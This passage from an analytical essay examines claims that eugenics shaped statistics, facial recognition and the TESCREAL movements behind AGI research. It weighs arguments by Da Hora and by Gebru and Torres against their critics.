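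A polemical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *most people endorse some form of eugenics*, stretches the word for the opposite purpose. It opens with a German couple, Susan and Patrick. The state forbade them to marry and imprisoned one of them for their relationship. In the real case they were brother and sister. Anyone who supports such a ban because of the risk to children accepts some limit on who may have children together, but need not accept any other limit. If the word covers both incest laws and the sterilization of truants, calling something eugenic neither condemns nor excuses it, and people have to argue instead about who decides, on what evidence, and what happens to the people concerned.

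### The statistics of Galton, Pearson and Fisher

Some critics object to the mathematics itself. Da Hora (2026) writes in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* that eugenicists developed the statistical methods behind machine learning, and did so to advance eugenics. Francis Galton discovered regression to the mean, Karl Pearson developed the correlation coefficient, and Ronald Fisher developed discriminant analysis, which finds the combination of measurements that best separates two groups.

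All three men did promote eugenics, and Galton and Pearson worked on correlation largely because they wanted to measure heredity. Da Hora says Pearson developed the correlation coefficient while he was professor of eugenics, but Pearson published his formula in 1896 and took that chair in 1911. Machine learning also draws on work by others. In 1805 Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares, still a standard way of fitting a model to data, as a tool for calculating the orbits of comets.

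A method's origin does not determine whether it works. Fisher introduced discriminant analysis in the *Annals of Eugenics* in 1936, using the size of petals and sepals to distinguish species of iris. The method sorts irises correctly regardless of his views about people. Researchers have also used correlation and regression against unfair selection, for instance to show that Asian-born women in California's institutions were sterilized at twice the usual rate. Brigham's averages were correct, but he wrongly treated time spent in America as if it could not affect a test score.

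Knowing a method's origins can still help people find mistakes in its use. Galton and Pearson were looking for heredity, and a researcher who finds that relatives resemble each other can easily mistake the effects of money and schooling for those of genes. Anyone who builds a score from family or genetic data should check for that error, as the sibling studies of embryo scores do.

Da Hora's main argument is about facial recognition software, which reduces a face in a scene of about two million pixel values to 512 numbers and compares these with stored numbers to get one similarity score. She thinks the harm begins when an institution treats the score as the person's identity and gives it more weight than what people who know that person could say. Better accuracy would not fix this, in her view, so she wants such systems abolished. She also thinks that standardizing faces continues an old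 habit of treating some people as normal and others as deviations. But she concedes that measurement is not wrong in itself, since that would make a thermometer an instrument of violence. Much of her complaint is therefore about institutions that put a number above everything else. That complaint applies more to Australia's aged care tool, whose fixed rules don't obviously derive from Galton's work, than to the formula for a correlation.

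### Gebru and Torres on the movements behind advanced AI

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a different claim, about the people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any mental task. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, describes the thinking behind much of the pursuit of AGI as "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

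TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements. Transhumanism favors using technology to enhance human bodies and minds. Extropianism and cosmism look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds, and singularitarianism expects a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism is a community that tries to reason better, effective altruism tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism gives great weight to the distant future. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces both AI enthusiasts and those who fear AI will end humanity back to these movements.

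According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres distinguish a first wave of eugenics, which tried to control who had children, from a second wave that began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. They place the TESCREAL movements in the second wave for several reasons. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other movements are closely connected to it. The same people often belong to several of the movements. Prominent members have made discriminatory remarks, put great emphasis on IQ or supported Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have also given the movements tens of billions of dollars.

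Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects that if such a link made someone a eugenicist, so would having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather. This is a good answer to those who judge a movement by its origins, for the same reason that Fisher's politics don't invalidate his statistics. But it doesn't address the evidence about what members of these movements believe today.

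Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, objects to treating the movements grouped under that label as one ideology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he thinks it could kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cost lives. Brennan grants that the two men share assumptions an outsider might miss, much as Republicans and Democrats both take voting for granted. But many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. The essay shows that the label is too broad, but it never addresses the charge of eugenics, so it doesn't rebut that charge against particular people.

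Other defenders concede more. The post *noticing the skulls longtermism edition* admits that some longtermist proposals could worsen inequality, but calls the claim that transhumanism is the same as eugenics "farcical". That claim is too strong, because wanting to offer everyone longer life or better memory differs from wanting to stop some people having children. But some connections to eugenics are current as well as historical. The forum post about Susan and Patrick, written partly in response to accusations of eugenics against effective altruists, defended the idea. Neither one writer's post nor a selection of offensive quotations can show what a movement thinks. A survey of members' views on heredity, race and reproduction would be much better evidence.

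The accusation has become part of a wider quarrel between researchers who study the present harms of AI and those who work on alignment, or making advanced AI do what people intend. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), some in the first group have claimed that all alignment concerns are fundamentally rooted in eugenics. That version of the accusation is hard to believe, because a person can fear losing control of a powerful machine without having any opinion about heredity.

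Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, try to support a related claim with data. They had language models classify 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract. The share devoted to AI safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, but only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Citing Gebru and Torres, they call this neglect a feature of the field's intellectual roots. But the result is partly due to their method. Each paper could belong to only one class, and they defined AI ethics as the class for harms such as discrimination, so a paper about racism in a powerful model would normally have counted as ethics. The figures show that two groups of researchers publish on different subjects, but not whether eugenics has anything to do with it.

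Gebru and Torres also make a good engineering argument for caution that does not depend on the history of eugenics. They argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so developers should build systems with a defined purpose. This applies directly to an office that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants, since the developer could not have tested the model on that office's criterion.
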